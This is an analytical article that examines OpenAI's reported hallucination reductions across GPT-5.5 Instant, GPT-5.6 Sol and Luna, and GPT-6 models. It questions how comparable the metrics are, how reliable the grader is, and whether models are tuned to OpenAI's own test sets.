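GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model for three months, but the version with the reported 52.5% reduction was in use for only a few weeks. OpenAI updated the model in late May and June, and some of its behaviour changed considerably. In the August system card, OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable answers on its gore test rose from 60% for the launch version to 80% after the May update and 83% after the June update. On sexual content, the share rose from 84% to 99%, then fell to 97%.

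It is unclear whether the updates also changed how often the model got facts wrong. In its written results on hallucinations, OpenAI compares the August models with "GPT-5.5 Instant" without saying which of the three versions it means.

### Two successors in August

On 6 August, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with two models. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, and Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for how much the model thinks before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the updated Sol gives both the instant answers and the slower, reasoned ones. The update covered only ordinary chats. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT's Work mode, "GPT-5.6 Sol" still meant the July version, so the August results don't apply there.

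OpenAI tested both models on the high-stakes, user-flagged and factuality-heavy sets, again using a grader with web access. The table shows how far the factual error rate fell compared with GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Prompt set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | about 60% | over 60% |
| Factuality-heavy | about 60% | about 30% |
| User-flagged | about 60% | about 30% |

In May, OpenAI gave no percentage for the factuality-heavy set, although it called that set its primary one. In the August figures, Luna improved about as much as Sol on medical, legal and financial prompts, but only half as much on the other two sets. Someone who saw only the high-stakes result would think the two models were equally accurate. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 100 false claims on the factuality-heavy set, Sol would make about 40 and Luna about 70, assuming all three made the same number of claims.

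OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model and probably stores fewer facts, but that would matter less on medical and legal questions if it searched the web more often for them. OpenAI may also have concentrated Luna's training on high-stakes subjects. A large improvement on high-stakes prompts might not extend to questions about history or household appliances. GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement could have been just as uneven, since its largest reported reduction was also on the high-stakes set.

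The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised OpenAI for not giving free users access to its best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than GPT-5.5 Instant, and The Decoder accepted this. The hallucination results support both points, since Luna made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on every set, but paying users got a model that was considerably more accurate on ordinary factual questions.

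### From false claims to faulty answers

In its August announcement, OpenAI reported that answers to financial, medical and legal prompts were 62% less likely to contain a factual error with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less likely with Sol. The 52.5% it advertised in May was a reduction in false claims. The new measure is more useful to someone who relies on a whole answer, but because the measures differ, the percentages don't show whether the August improvement was larger than the one in May.

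The 68% is surprisingly high if Sol's claim-level error rate fell by about 60%. When errors are independent and answers contain the same number of claims, the share of faulty answers can't fall by a larger percentage than the share of false claims. OpenAI may have rounded loosely when it wrote "roughly 60%", and it doesn't specify whether that figure refers to claims or answers. Otherwise, Sol's answers must have contained fewer claims, or its errors must have been concentrated in fewer answers.

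Some evidence suggests that Sol's answers contained fewer claims. OpenAI designed it to give more focused answers, and on HealthBench they were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, although they were 4% longer on the version for clinicians. Making fewer claims per answer would further reduce the share of answers with at least one false claim. Suppose the rate of false claims falls by 60%, from 4% to 1.6%. If both models make 20 independent claims per answer, the share of answers with a false claim falls from 56% to 28%, a reduction of 51%. If the newer model makes only 16, the share falls to 23%, a reduction of 59%.

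One of OpenAI's sample conversations shows that a shorter answer can leave out useful information. A user in San Francisco asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant predicts a dry ride and adds details about wind, temperature and fog, as well as an official warning about high surf and rip currents. Sol gives the same basic answer but omits the beach warning. OpenAI prefers Sol's answer because it keeps only what the rider needs. That is reasonable if the cyclist only wants to stay dry, but a cyclist who decides to swim would need the warning. Sol's answer also contains fewer statements that a grader could mark as wrong.

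The amount of reasoning could also affect the results, but OpenAI doesn't specify which setting it used for the hallucination test. The lowest setting would give the fairest comparison with GPT-5.5 Instant, because at the highest, part of the reduction would come from extra reasoning that most users never ask for.

### GPT-6 in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the two models' progress, including in factuality, to training methods similar to Astra's. *GPT-6 Sol vient de sortir* (Rakt, 2026), an article on the French technology site Journal du Geek, says in its headline that ChatGPT's new AI makes half as many errors at half the price.

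The price comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the error comparison probably is too. "Half as many errors" could refer to claims or answers, and to high-stakes prompts or a much broader set. Readers therefore can't judge the accuracy of a medical answer from this headline any better than they could from "52.5% fewer hallucinations" in May.

A week after GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* again lists factuality among the areas of improvement. On 7 October the company published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for an updated version of the two September models. The next day, Moon's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6 to both free and paying users.

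If OpenAI still splits the defaults as it did in August, free and Go users now get GPT-6 Luna, and Plus and Pro users get a version of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's models described GPT-5.6 Luna as the incoming default for free and Go users, but that fits August better than December. The latest major release probably didn't change the free default, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol but not of Luna.

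OpenAI has also changed how it presents the results. In August, it described the user-flagged set and two others in a single section on hallucinations. The October card has a separate heading for performance in user-flagged cases, as does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra later that month. Separate results for these cases help show whether OpenAI has fixed known failures, but they are less useful for estimating how often a new model fails.

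### Multiplying the reductions

It is tempting to combine the results from March, May and August. On the high-stakes set, OpenAI reported reductions of 26.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant with web access, 52.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant and about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of the original error rate that remains would be

0.732 × 0.475 × 0.40 = 0.139

or about 14%. To show what this would mean for a user, the table assumes that 10% of claims were false at the start and that errors are independent.

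| Model | False claims per 1,000 | Chance of an error in an answer with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Models before GPT-5.3 Instant | 100 | 88% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 73 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 35 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 24% |

The rate of false claims falls by 86% in this example, but about one long answer in four still contains a mistake.

The 14% estimate is unreliable because the three reductions may not be comparable. March's 26.8% may refer to answers instead of claims, and if its "prior models" baseline was an average of several models, the calculation doesn't start from any single model that people used.

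The May and August results both include GPT-5.5 Instant, but possibly different versions of it. OpenAI writes in the August card that figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, which suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant was tested with its June update. But its HealthBench scores and average answer length are the same as in May, so at least those figures appear to come from the launch version.

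If OpenAI used the June update for the hallucination test and that version made 20% fewer errors than the launch version, the calculation would need another factor of 0.8, and 11% of the original error rate would remain. If the updates had instead led to 20% more errors, 17% would remain.

OpenAI may also have replaced some prompts or changed the grader. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that, for such reasons, scores on its safety tests are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. A percentage reduction is somewhat less affected by such changes than a score, because OpenAI runs both models on the same version of the test. But if the questions in August were easier to answer with a web search than those in May, multiplying the two reductions would not measure progress on either set.

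The grader's false alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose it finds every real error but also wrongly rejects five in every 1,000 true claims. Of the 14 false claims per 1,000 that it reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, about five would actually be true. The true error rate would have fallen to about 9% of the starting level, not 14%. The reported improvement could just as easily be too large if the grader shares more of the newer models' misconceptions and so misses more of their errors.

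Even the rounding affects the estimate, because "roughly 60%" could mean anything from about 55% to 65%, which would leave between 12% and 16% of the original errors. The direction of the change is much better supported than its size. OpenAI reported large reductions on high-stakes prompts three times in a row, and only a very unfavourable combination of these problems would cancel out all three.

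### Progress on the test and progress in use

After several releases with tests of this kind, OpenAI's models could also improve faster on the test than in ordinary use.

This can happen when a developer chooses between candidate models. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 2%, and tests each on 1,000 claims. If the results vary independently by chance, the lowest measured error rate will average about 1.3%. The developer could then release that version and report an error rate about a third below the true one, but on new prompts the measured rate would return to about 2%. With 10,000 claims per version, the apparent improvement would shrink to about a tenth, which is one reason the size of OpenAI's test matters.

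Chance of this kind can't easily explain a 60% reduction on a large test, but repeatedly developing models against the same questions could have a more lasting effect. If the high-stakes set had many questions about drug doses and few about insurance contracts, researchers would tend to keep changes that helped with doses. The score would rise, but people asking about insurance would notice little improvement.

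Luna's results fit this concern, because it improved most on the kind of prompts whose results OpenAI advertises. But high-stakes questions may instead be where Luna benefits most from searching. Sol improved by a similar amount on all three sets, which makes it less likely that OpenAI tuned it narrowly to medical, legal and financial prompts. Sol could still suit OpenAI's grader particularly well, because all three sets are OpenAI's own.

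Luna's health scores are another reason for caution. Its error rate on high-stakes prompts fell by over 60%, but its HealthBench score before length adjustment was 50.7, almost the same as GPT-5.5 Instant's 50.9. Luna improved on clinicians' questions, but the nearly unchanged HealthBench score suggests that its answers didn't get better in every way that matters to patients.

OpenAI's models have also improved on tests the company did not write. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol, while accuracy rose by eight points. If GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, the number of wrong answers fell by 22% to 28%. In April, GPT-5.5 Thinking's hallucination rate on the same test was 86%.

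OpenAI wrote neither the questions nor the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, so this is good evidence that its models are now more likely to admit ignorance. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, where the models can search and usually give longer answers. When GPT-6.1 Sol failed to get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

OpenAI could improve its hallucination test by setting aside prompts and a second grader that its developers never use while they work on a model. It took a similar precaution when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra could resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). AI models wrote the attacks, and half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra therefore couldn't succeed merely by learning the habits of the attackers it had trained against.

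GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra in the jailbreak tests. OpenAI said this was expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The same reasoning applies to the user-flagged set, which was also built around older models' failures.

On 22 September OpenAI corrected the HealthBench figures it had published for Astra on 3 September, because it had set up the test incorrectly. The correction is to OpenAI's credit, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding the mistake themselves, and they would also have little chance of finding one in the hallucination test.

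The most direct check would be to compare the test results with real conversations. The August card includes such a comparison for self-harm. In simulated conversations on that subject, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. But when OpenAI tried Sol with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated test made Sol look worse than it appeared to be in use, and a hallucination test could just as well make a model look better than it is.

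OpenAI's August card gives no such comparison for hallucinations. OpenAI could test how much of the improvement carries over to real conversations by randomly assigning users to GPT-5.5 Instant or one of its successors during the same weeks. It could then check their conversations with the monitors used to measure June's 71% fall in flagged health answers.
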